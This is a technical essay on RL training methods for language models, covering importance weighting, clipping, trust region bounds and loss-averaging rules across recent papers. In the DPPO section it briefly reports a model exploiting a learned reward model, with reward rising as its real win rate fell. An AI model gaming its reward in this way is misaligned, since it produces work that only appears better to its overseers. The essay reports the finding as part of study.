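Training is faster when it uses stale samples, which come from an earlier version of the model. A long response takes a long time to generate, and extra processors do not shorten that time, so engineers sample a large batch at once, split it into mini-batches and update the model after each one. All but the first mini-batch are therefore stale by the time they are used. In asynchronous systems, workers keep generating while the trainer updates the model, so one version may generate the start of a response and a later version the end.

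The training–inference discrepancy exists even when the parameters are identical. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute it to rounding. The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, and the training and inference engines add in different orders. Inference engines also often use lower numerical precision to save time and memory.

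Mixture-of-experts models enlarge both factors. In each layer, a router activates the few experts with the highest scores, so a tiny numerical change near the cut-off can swap one expert for another and greatly change the output. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of staleness on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which has 48 layers, in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. After one update, about 10 percent of the experts the model activated for the same response were different.

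### The sum of ratios as a first-order approximation

With responses from $\mu$, the exact gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{T} \rho_j\Big) R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The product varies so much between responses that trainers rarely use it. The Qwen team's paper of December 2025, by Zheng and colleagues, shows what the usual substitute computes. Write each ratio as $\rho_t = 1 + \delta_t$. Multiplying out the product gives

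$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1+\delta_t) = 1 + \sum_t \delta_t + \sum_{i<j} \delta_i \delta_j + \dots$$

If the deviations are small enough, only the first two terms matter. The expected reward under $\pi_\theta$ is the average of the product times $R$ over responses from $\mu$. Replacing the product with $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$ and differentiating leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

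which is REINFORCE with each token weighted by its own ratio. The token-level objective is therefore a first-order approximation to the sequence-level one, and the two gradients coincide when $\pi_\theta = \mu$.

The longer the response, the smaller the deviations must be for the approximation to hold. If every ratio in a 1,000-token response is 1.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. If every ratio is 1.01, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11. A 1,000-token response has 499,500 pairs of tokens, so the neglected pair terms add up to 0.005 in the first case and 50 in the second. In a ten-token response, a 1 percent deviation per token would cause little error.

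In these examples all the ratios fall on the same side of 1, which is the worst case. Each ratio averages exactly 1 under $\mu$, so deviations above and below 1 partly cancel. If each deviation is +0.01 or −0.01 at random, their sum over 1,000 tokens is typically about 0.3 in magnitude, and the approximation is still usable. Numerical noise may behave roughly like this. Changes from training do not always, because an update that favours a certain style or line of reasoning raises the probability of many tokens in similar responses together.

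### Four ways to weight a token

Several algorithms are compromises between the single-token ratio and the full product. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which the Qwen team introduced in July 2025, assigns every token the geometric mean of all the ratios in the response. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes cumulative token policy optimisation (CTPO), which assigns token $t$ the product of the ratios up to and including its own.

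A two-token example shows the bias of each correction. Suppose the old policy writes B first with probability 0.5 and then A with probability 0.5, while the current policy makes the same choices with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7. Only the response BA earns a reward of 1. The table gives the average gradient for the score of B at the first step and for the score of A after B, leaving out clipping and division by length.

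| Weight on token $t$ | Algorithm | First token | Second token | Standard deviation over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\prod_{j=1}^{T} \rho_j$ | exact correction | 0.168 | 0.126 | 145 |
| $\prod_{j=1}^{t} \rho_j$ | CTPO | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.1 at the first token, 145 at the last |
| $\rho_t$ | GRPO | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| $\big(\prod_{j=1}^{T} \rho_j\big)^{1/T}$ | GSPO | 0.130 | 0.097 | 0.003 |
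| 1 | no correction | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0 |

The last column is for a longer response whose token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues show that the product of $t$ such ratios has variance $(1 + 0.1^2)^t - 1$, which grows exponentially with $t$. With 1,000 tokens, the full product averages 1, but a typical response gets a weight of about 0.007 and a rare one gets a weight in the thousands, so a few responses determine the whole update.

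The biases depend on which policy generates each part of the response. The full product gives the right estimate for a response generated entirely by the current policy. A single ratio gives the estimate for a response in which the current policy samples token $t$ and the old policy generates the rest. CTPO's weight corrects the text before the token but leaves the completion to the old policy, so its estimate is right for the second token in the example and wrong for the first.

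Zhang and colleagues prove that CTPO's weight is unbiased and has lower variance than the full product, because the later ratios average 1 and only add noise. The proof assumes that each token's advantage is the true one under the current policy and depends only on the text up to that token. In their experiments, however, every token gets the advantage of the whole response, as in GRPO. The reward then depends on a completion sampled from the old policy, so the proof no longer applies. The remaining bias is smaller than GRPO's in the example, since CTPO has only one of GRPO's two errors.

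GSPO's weight is not an exact correction for any part of the response. An importance ratio has to average 1 over samples from the old policy, but the geometric mean averages less than 1 whenever the two policies differ. Taking the root also nearly removes the correction. In the 1,000-token example, almost all of GSPO's weights would lie within about 1 percent of 1.

The Qwen team defended GSPO with the principle that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". It also argued that a per-token ratio cannot correct anything, because training draws only one sample from each next-token distribution. That argument would also rule out whole-response ratios, since any particular long response usually appears only once in training. Both kinds of importance weights work by averaging over the batch. In its own December paper, which has the same first author, the team justifies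 per-token ratios through the first-order approximation and uses them in its experiments.

### What clipping limits

PPO and GRPO limit the effect of large ratios by clipping. For each token they maximise

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\, A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the clip function moves a value outside the range to the nearest end of it. If $A$ is positive and the ratio is already above $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, the token contributes no gradient, so the update has no further reason to raise its probability. If $A$ is negative, the same happens below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$. Typical limits are 0.2 and 0.27.

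Clipping each token's ratio doesn't bound the change in the distribution over responses. If each of a thousand tokens has a ratio of 1.2, every token is within the limits, but the response has become about $10^{79}$ times as likely. Clipping a token also removes only that token's own contribution to the gradient. Because all tokens share the same parameters, updates for other tokens can still move its probability further from its old value.

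The ratio of one sampled token is a poor measure of how much the model's distribution has changed, even at a single step. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO stops raising it, although only 1 percent of the probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81, which is inside the usual clipping range, although 19 percent of the probability has moved. They also found that the tokens GRPO clipped most often included many numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since". When they removed the clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned faster.

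Clipping is also one-sided. If the advantage is negative and the ratio is large, the formula keeps the full ratio, which makes sense when the policy has really become more likely to make a bad choice. Li and colleagues point out that the large ratio may instead be numerical noise from expert routing, in which case a huge false gradient gets through. Their example is a ratio of about 900, from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 in the two engines. However, they assign the 0.9 to the inference engine, which would make the ratio about 0.001. A ratio of 900 requires the inference engine to have sampled a token that it gave a probability of 0.001, which is rare for any one token but not over thousands of them.

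GSPO clips whole responses, using the geometric mean of their per-token probability ratios. The Qwen team set the limits at 0.9997 and 1.0004. For a 1,000-token response, these correspond to limits of 0.74 and 1.49 on the product of the ratios, so a small change in the response's probability can drop it from the update. The limits loosen quickly with length, reaching 0.05 and 55 at 10,000 tokens. Because the weights are so close to 1, GSPO probably has most of its effect through which responses it drops.

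### Error bounds for long responses

Trust region methods, the theory behind PPO, guarantee improvement as long as each update stays close enough to the old policy. Let $L$ be the improvement that the token-level objective predicts,

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[R(x,y) \sum_t (\rho_t - 1)\Big],$$

and let the error be the difference between $L$ and the true change in expected reward. If $L$ is larger than the largest possible error, the policy must have improved.

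The error arises because $L$ evaluates new token choices after prefixes that the old policy wrote, but the new policy will write different prefixes. For rewards between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues show that each position contributes at most 4 times the product of the largest change in any next-token distribution and the change in the distribution of prefixes up to that position. Both changes are measured by total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that has moved, from 0 to 1. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.

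The table gives the results for 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 between the two policies' next-token distributions after any prefix.

| How the bound limits the change in prefixes | Growth with length | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up the largest next-token change over all earlier steps (classical) | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| Adds up KL divergences first, then applies Pinsker's inequality | $T^{3/2}$ | 35.0 |
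| Uses the KL divergence between whole responses, here 0.01 | $T$ | 8.2 |

The second method is tighter because KL divergences add up along a response, so the total variation grows only with the square root of the position. The third also requires the whole-response divergence to be small. A whole-response divergence of 0.01 averages about 0.0000024 per token, far below the permitted maximum.

Li and colleagues' guarantee is vacuous in this example, although they call it the first that is not vacuous for long responses. The token-level objective would have to predict a gain of more than 8.2 to prove that the policy had improved, but no reward can exceed 1. Measuring total variation directly can lower the bound to 4.1, which is still too high. For the second bound to fall below 1, the largest per-token KL divergence would have to be under 0.000003.

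A simpler argument limits the damage a single update can do. If the KL divergence between the distributions over whole responses before and after the update is 0.01, their total variation distance is at most 0.07, so the average reward can rise or fall by at most 0.07. However, the theory does not guarantee that a long series of such updates will increase the average reward.

### Masking whole responses

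All of Li and colleagues' bounds contain the largest divergence at any token. They argue that neither clipping nor dropping individual tokens from the loss can control this maximum, because both change the gradient and leave the two policies as far apart as before. Their method, trust region masking, works on whole responses:

1. The inference engine stores its next-token scores while it writes.
2. The training engine computes its own next-token distributions for the same text.
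3. The trainer calculates the exact KL divergence at every position.
4. If the largest value in a response exceeds a threshold, the whole response contributes nothing to the gradient.

Masking doesn't provide the missing guarantee either, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The mask removes nothing if the divergence is below the threshold after every prefix, and if the divergence is above the threshold after any prefix, the bound doesn't apply, however few responses the trainer discards. In practice, masking removes the responses with the most extreme ratios, and the share of responses that pass is a useful warning sign. Li and colleagues recommend keeping this share above 70 percent.

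Long responses are more likely to fail the test. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, 90 percent of 1,000-token responses pass, but only 37 percent of 10,000-token ones. The method therefore trains less on long reasoning, and the paper proposes variants that adjust for length.

In tests with Qwen3-8B-Base on competition mathematics, training was less stable with per-token clipping than with unclipped per-token ratios. Masking kept training stable with a threshold on either the largest KL divergence in a response (0.05) or the average (0.001). When these thresholds were doubled, each failed on its own, but using both worked. These settings are far from those of the theory, since the second bound in the table would be about 2,600 for a largest divergence of 0.05 and 4,096 tokens.

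### Whether average divergence is enough

Qi and colleagues start from an exact formula for the error:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = L - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[R(x,y) \sum_t (\rho_t - 1)\Big(1 - \prod_{j>t} \rho_j\Big)\Big]$$

Each term multiplies a change at one token by a change in the text after it, so the error is second-order. The change in the later text, measured in total variation, is at most 1. Using that limit, they show that for rewards between 0 and 1 the error is at most 4 times the expected sum of the total variation distances at all the tokens. This bound has no term for the largest divergence.

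This contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that controlling only the average is "provably insufficient". Their proof uses a prefix that occurs with a tiny probability $p$ and has a KL divergence of 1, while all other prefixes have a divergence of 0. The total divergence is then $p$ and the maximum is 1, so a small total does not imply a small maximum. But a prefix that almost never occurs hardly affects the expected reward, so the proof doesn't show that the maximum has to be small.

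The bound of Qi and colleagues weakens as responses get longer, because the quantity they call an average is a sum over tokens. In the 4,096-token example, the bound could be as high as 18. It falls below 1 only if the sum stays below 0.25, or 0.00006 per token.

Their algorithm, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), keeps the structure of PPO but limits updates based on how much probability has moved rather than on the ratio. The simplest version compares the probability of the sampled token under the two policies, $\lvert \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \mu(y_t \mid s_t) \rvert$. If the difference exceeds a threshold of 0.15 or 0.2, DPPO blocks updates that would increase it. In the earlier example, the rare token's probability can now keep rising. The common token's probability has fallen by 0.19, so the lower threshold blocks further decreases, but the higher one does not yet. A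 version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

DPPO is still a per-token rule and does not enforce the bound that motivates it. A single token at the threshold of 0.2 uses most of the 0.25 that the bound would allow for a whole response. The evidence for DPPO is therefore experimental.

### The Qwen team's 30B experiments

The Qwen team tested the first-order account on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. They trained it on 4,096 mathematics problems with a reward of 0 or 1, and tested it on 90 competition problems with 32 answers each. They ran inference at 8-bit precision and training at 16-bit to increase the discrepancy between the engines. The baseline algorithm, MiniRL, is REINFORCE with per-token ratios, per-token clipping and the group's mean reward subtracted from each reward. Each gradient step used 1,024 responses.

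With one update per batch there is no staleness, so the ratios correct only for the difference between the engines. MiniRL gave the best accuracy and the most stable training in this setting. Without the ratios, the model's entropy dropped sharply and training soon collapsed. Dividing each response's loss by its length kept training stable but lowered accuracy.

These results only partly support the theory. Dividing by length and leaving out the ratios both break the first-order approximation, but only leaving out the ratios made training unstable. Dividing by length changes how much each response counts. Leaving out the ratios leaves a mismatch uncorrected, and that mismatch can grow during training.

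The team also tested routing replay, which makes the training engine reuse earlier expert choices. Vanilla routing replay reuses the choices that the training engine made with the old parameters, which reduces staleness. Rollout routing replay reuses the inference engine's choices, which reduces both staleness and the discrepancy between the engines. The drawback of both methods is that the model being trained differs slightly from the one that will run later, which will choose its own experts.

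With one update per batch, rollout replay reduced the measured discrepancy but did not improve accuracy, and it did not prevent the collapse when the ratios were missing. An earlier study by Ma and colleagues found a benefit in this setting. The Qwen team suggests the difference may come from that study's shorter runs, of at most 180 steps, and its higher inference precision.

With several updates per batch, training collapsed early if either clipping or replay was left out. Vanilla replay worked better with two updates per batch. With four or eight, rollout replay worked better, and vanilla replay eventually failed. According to the team, this is because vanilla replay leaves the model unchanged during the first update, an advantage that matters less as the number of updates grows. Once training was stable, runs with one or several updates per batch reached similar peak accuracy, so reusing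 a batch made training faster without clearly making the final model worse.

### Disagreements about the trust region

Qi and colleagues dispute two of MiniRL's design choices. MiniRL decides whether to clip by comparing the current policy with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy with the old parameters in the training engine. DPPO compares it with $\mu$, the policy that generated the text. This also avoids an extra pass through the model, which Qi and colleagues estimate takes about 25 percent of the training compute.

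The test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a sound algorithm should approach 100 percent accuracy. DPPO came close to this, but training collapsed with MiniRL and with unclipped per-token ratios. Changing only DPPO's comparison policy from $\mu$ to $\pi_{\text{old}}$ also caused a collapse, which is good evidence that the choice of comparison policy matters in this setting.

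They then looked for the smallest intervention that would stabilise training without clipping. Blocking updates that penalise a token whose probability has already fallen by more than 0.5 was enough, and these updates never made up more than 0.5 percent of the total. Raising the threshold to 0.8 blocked too few updates. The collapse therefore appears to be caused by a small number of harsh penalties on tokens that had been likely under the model, and per-token ratios give those tokens no more weight than others.

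The other dispute concerns truncation, which caps large importance ratios. Qi and colleagues found that a cap of 3 made the small model collapse earlier, and they suspect the cap suppresses rare but useful tokens. But the Qwen team used a cap of 5 in all its MiniRL runs, and Qi and colleagues adopted 5 as the default in their larger experiments, so the harm may be specific to the lower cap or to the small model.

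In five larger setups, four of them with 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and ended with higher scores. DPPO without routing replay also outperformed the baselines that used it. These results do not settle the dispute with the Qwen team, because the GRPO baseline in these experiments also compared the current policy with $\mu$, and none of the baselines was MiniRL. The stability test used a dense model, which has no expert routing.

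DPPO also outperformed GRPO with a learned reward model. After 150 steps of DPPO, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 80.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 77.1 percent for GRPO and 59.4 percent before training. With more training, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell, so a better trust region around the old policy did not stop the model from exploiting the reward model.

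### Comparisons of the weights

The Qwen team compared GSPO with GRPO on the same 30-billion-parameter base model, using four updates per batch. GRPO needed routing replay to converge, but GSPO did not. GSPO scored higher in mathematics and programming with the same amount of computation, and the team used it to train its Qwen3 models. GSPO also clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO, which the team takes as a sign that GRPO's per-token gradients are noisy. The result would also fit the calculation above, in which GSPO's tight limit on whole responses accounts for most of its effect.

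Other groups have found smaller differences, mostly with dense models. The table gives average accuracy over each group's own set of mathematics benchmarks.

| Tested by | Model | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 43.2 | 47.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 54.6 | 55.5 |
| Min and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 39.7 | 39.3 |
| Min and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 53.1 | 53.6 |
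| Lai-Dang and Shin | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 26.8 | 27.1 |

In *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences*, Min, Liu and colleagues (2026) mix the two weights, using more of the per-token ratio where the model is uncertain about the next token. This raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average to 44.3. CISPO, which truncates per-token ratios but never blocks a token's gradient, reached 43.8 in the same test, although it was among the methods that collapsed in Qi and colleagues' experiments. In *HISPO*, Lai-Dang and Shin (2026) take the geometric mean over segments that end where the model's uncertainty peaks. They report small gains on most benchmarks, but their method also gives more weight to uncertain segments, so the gains may not come from taking the mean over segments.

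CTPO scored highest in Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, with 51.4 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 58.8 for the 14-billion one. The models could write and run Python code over up to five turns and 8,000 tokens. The spread of the logarithm of CTPO's cumulative product grows in proportion to the square root of the token's position, so the method widens its clipping limits at the same rate on a log scale. The limits on the product are about 0.98 and 1.05 at the first token, and 0.11 and 87 at the 8,000th.

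Most of the gain seems to depend on the adaptive clipping limits. With fixed limits of 0.5 and 5, the larger model scored 55.7, almost the same as GSPO. The fixed limits clipped up to 20 percent of late tokens and hardly any early ones, while the adaptive limits clipped 5 to 10 percent at all positions. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about clipping than about the advantage of a less biased weight. Three quarters of the improvement also came from one benchmark of 30 problems, AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 55.5 to 65.0.

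### Diffusion language models

All these weights assume that the model gives each token a probability conditioned on its prefix, which diffusion language models do not do. They start from a response made entirely of mask symbols and fill it in over several steps, in no fixed order. Many different sequences of steps can produce the same text, so computing its exact probability would mean adding up the probabilities of all of them.

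In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) substitute the evidence lower bound (ELBO) for the log-probability of the whole response. To estimate it, the trainer hides a random share $m$ of the tokens, adds up the log-probabilities the model gives the hidden tokens, and divides the sum by $m$. The average over many random choices is never higher than the response's true log-probability.

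Earlier methods tried to keep GRPO's per-token ratios. One of them, d1, used the probability of each token given only the prompt, which ignores the rest of the response. Others split the ELBO into one term per token. The terms sum to a valid bound, but an individual term does not correspond to any probability, so the ratio of two terms is not an importance ratio.

The method of Ou and colleagues, ESPO, treats the response as one action and gives it the weight

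$$\exp\left(\frac{\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{old}}(y)}{T}\right).$$

ESPO takes its division by length from GSPO, because without it the weights became extremely large or small. It therefore has GSPO's bias, and it adds a second one because the difference between two lower bounds can be higher or lower than the true difference in log-probability, depending on how tight each bound is.

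A test on small Sudoku puzzles varied the two design choices separately. With d1's approximation, the model learned little whether the weights were per token or per response. With the ELBO, training with per-token weights worked at first and then collapsed, while training with a single weight per response was stable and earned the highest reward.

The next table shows accuracy for two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, averaged over three response lengths. Each task has its own trained model. "Earlier" is the better result of d1 and another method, wd1.

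| Task | LLaDA | Earlier | ESPO | Dream | Earlier | ESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 80.1 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.3 |
| MATH | 37.0 | 37.7 | 39.5 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 46.0 |
| Countdown | 18.7 | 48.3 | 81.0 | 11.2 | 36.3 | 66.8 |
| Sudoku | 15.7 | 23.1 | 86.0 | 8.5 | 61.7 | 71.8 |

ESPO's large gains are in Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and in Sudoku. In both, one wrong entry makes the whole answer wrong, and Ou and colleagues attribute the gains to this need for global consistency. On the two math problem sets, ESPO's lead over the earlier methods is at most two points.

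## Averaging the loss over tokens and over responses

Once every token has an advantage and an importance ratio, the trainer has to combine thousands of token losses into one number. Training code usually averages them, but the several ways of averaging weight tokens differently, and some change the objective.

### Three rules

Take a batch of $N$ responses, where response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, and let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the loss of its $t$-th token. Three rules are common:

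- Response averaging, the rule in GRPO, averages within each response and then across responses: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$.
- Token averaging, the rule in *DAPO* (2025), divides the total loss by the total number of tokens: $\frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t}$.
- A constant divisor, the rule in Dr. GRPO, uses a fixed number $C$, such as the maximum response length: $\frac{1}{NC}\sum_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t}$. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

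Suppose a batch contains a correct response of 100 tokens with advantage +1 and a wrong response of 400 tokens with advantage −1, and $C$ is 1,000.

| Rule | Weight per token, correct | Weight per token, wrong | Total weight, correct | Total weight, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response averaging | 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Token averaging | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Constant divisor | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

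Response averaging gives the two responses equal weight, so each token in the shorter, correct response counts four times as much as a token in the longer one. The other two rules weight all tokens equally, so the longer response has four times the total weight.

### Which rule follows the expected reward

The REINFORCE gradient is a plain sum over tokens with no division by length, and a constant divisor only rescales it. For on-policy samples, the constant divisor is therefore the one rule of the three whose average update is always proportional to the gradient of the expected reward. (Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by their standard deviation.)

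The value of $C$ hardly matters with AdamW, the usual optimiser, if there is no KL penalty. AdamW divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) shows that, as a result, multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves training almost unchanged. The same argument applies to dividing the loss by $C$.

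Within one batch, token averaging gives an update in the same direction as dividing the summed loss by a constant. But token averaging divides by the number of tokens, which varies between batches, so each token counts for less in a batch with long responses. Averaging over more responses reduces the relative variation in the divisor, which brings the rule closer to a constant divisor. The formula in *DAPO* averages over only the responses to one prompt. If the responses to one prompt total 5,000 tokens and those to another total 500, each token in the first group has a tenth of the weight of a token in the second.

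The training software can also change how the loss is averaged. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a paper on a medical reasoning model, reports that its token averaging covered only each processor's local batch, so the loss varied slightly with the local batch size. If each processor holds only one response, averaging the processors' results is the same as averaging over responses.

### What response averaging optimises

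All tokens in a response have the same advantage $A$, so the average on-policy update under response averaging is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{A(x,y)}{|y|}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big].$$

This is the REINFORCE gradient for a different reward, the advantage divided by the length. With advantages of ±1, a correct response earns 0.01 if it has 100 tokens and 0.0025 if it has 400, and a wrong response loses the same amounts. A model can therefore remove three quarters of the penalty for a wrong answer by making it four times as long. Overall, the rule favours short correct responses and long wrong ones.

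Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's objective does not contain it. They suspect that the practice comes from pretraining, where every example fills a context of fixed length, so dividing by length only scales the loss by a constant.

Response averaging also affects the opening tokens that several responses share. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if all tokens had equal weight, the updates to a token shared by every response would cancel out. In the example, response averaging leaves a net weight of $0.005 - 0.00125 = 0.00375$ in favour of the shared opening, only because the correct response was shorter. Fontana and colleagues argue that this encourages shorter answers whether or not length is related to quality.

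*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that reports the objects in crowded images, so its output grows with the number of objects. Early in training, shorter outputs are more likely to have positive advantages. Response averaging then pushes the model to report fewer objects, so the developers switched to a constant divisor.

### Length and the balance of positive and negative examples

Wrong responses are often longer than correct ones, so token averaging often gives them more total weight. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this "sign-length coupling" and treats it as a bias. *EviRover* (2026) makes the same objection for agents, whose runs get longer with every repeated search and failed attempt.

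The coupling is also present in the exact gradient, so it is not a statistical bias and does not push the policy in a wrong direction on average.

Dr. GRPO's constant divisor adds noise, because longer responses have noisier gradients. *VL Norm* (2025) and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) both identify high variance as a drawback of this divisor. The problem is worst when a few responses are extremely long. With 15 responses of 1,000 tokens and one of 15,000, the long response has half of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 3.75 instead of 16.

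Balanced Aggregation (BA), the method of Huang and colleagues, averages over tokens separately for responses with positive and negative advantages. If $k$ of the $G$ responses in a group have positive advantages, the objective is

$$\frac{k}{G}\,\mathcal{L}_+ + \frac{G-k}{G}\,\mathcal{L}_-,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_+$ and $\mathcal{L}_-$ are the two token averages. In the two-response example this gives the same weights as response averaging. The two rules differ when the correct responses, or the wrong ones, vary in length among themselves.

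For rewards of 0 or 1, BA is equivalent to token averaging with a different baseline, apart from a scale factor for each group. GRPO's baseline is the share of responses that are correct, whereas BA in effect uses the share of tokens that belong to correct responses. In the example that share is 0.2, so correct responses get an advantage of 0.8 and incorrect ones −0.2. Their sizes have the same 4 to 1 ratio as the per-token weights of response averaging. If noise grows in proportion to length, this length-weighted baseline minimises it. With large groups, BA's average update for each prompt still points toward higher expected reward.

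### Experiments on accuracy

Huang and colleagues trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps. The table shows average accuracy over six tests, first the highest value during training and then the value at the last step.

| Model and training set | Response averaging | Token averaging | BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
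| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

They conclude that token averaging suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and response averaging suits Qwen3-1.7B, but each model has one result that goes the other way. BA has the highest final accuracy in three of the four settings but the highest peak accuracy in only two, so its main benefit seems to be stability late in training.

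Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to their response lengths. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's lengths varied more, which makes the unequal token weights of response averaging more harmful. Qwen3-1.7B had a larger gap between the lengths of correct and wrong responses, which makes the coupling in token averaging more harmful. Huang and colleagues also show that the loss drifted well above zero under token averaging. This drift confirms the imbalance but doesn't show that it is harmful, since Fontana and colleagues point out that the value of this loss does not reliably indicate whether the policy is improving.

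Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, compared token averaging with response averaging on two versions of Qwen3-8B. The base model learned faster and reached higher accuracy with token averaging, especially on hard problems. The aligned version, which had already been post-trained, did better with response averaging in most settings. They attribute this to aligned models already reasoning stably and not needing equal token weights. However, in their baseline runs, further training raised the accuracy of aligned models by only about 2 percent, which left little room for a difference between the two methods.

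*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) reports that response averaging was unstable with Qwen3-1.7B-Base but stable with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Length variation may also explain this result. For responses to the same prompt, the standard deviation of length was 1.10 times the mean in the base model and 0.45 times the mean in the distilled one. Under response averaging, the base model's wrong responses also became much longer than its correct ones, as the theory predicts.

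The three studies are therefore consistent with the explanation that base models write responses of very uneven length and post-trained models do not. The evidence is still correlational, because none of the studies changed the length distribution while keeping the model fixed.

Token averaging also produced only a small gain in *DAPO*. Adding it to a run that already included several other changes raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 41 to 42 percent, whereas the next change, to how prompts are selected, raised it to 50 percent. *DAPO* kept token averaging mainly because it made training more stable and the growth in response length healthier.

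### Opposite effects on response length

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, without lowering accuracy. This result suggests that the averaging rule caused part of the growth in length, which many researchers had taken as a sign that a model was learning to reason. The experiment doesn't isolate that rule, because Dr. GRPO also changes how advantages are scaled.

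Removing the same factor from GSPO had the opposite effect and made responses longer. GSPO's geometric mean puts a factor of $1/|y|$ into the gradient, so it weights tokens much as response averaging does. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes LUSPO, which cancels this factor by multiplying each response's loss by its length. The table gives the paper's results, with average accuracy in percent and average length in tokens.

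| Model | Tests | GSPO accuracy | LUSPO accuracy | GSPO length | LUSPO length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | four in mathematics | 37.3 | 41.3 | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 6,757 | 11,014 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | six with images | 43.6 | 45.6 | not given | not given |

The two findings are compatible, since dividing by length shortens correct responses and lengthens wrong ones. The net effect depends on which kind of response dominates the update. Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that GSPO's clipping removes more wrong responses than correct ones, so the pressure towards short correct answers dominates. They say the two effects roughly cancel in plain GRPO, so the bias matters little there. This claim conflicts with the Dr. GRPO experiment, in which a small model's responses grew longer under plain GRPO.

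The training data also affects response length. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the image model on one dataset, its responses steadily got shorter with GSPO but longer with GRPO under the same settings. After they added harder mathematics problems, responses got longer with GSPO too, but LUSPO still scored higher than GSPO, at 45.9 percent compared with 43.6 percent.

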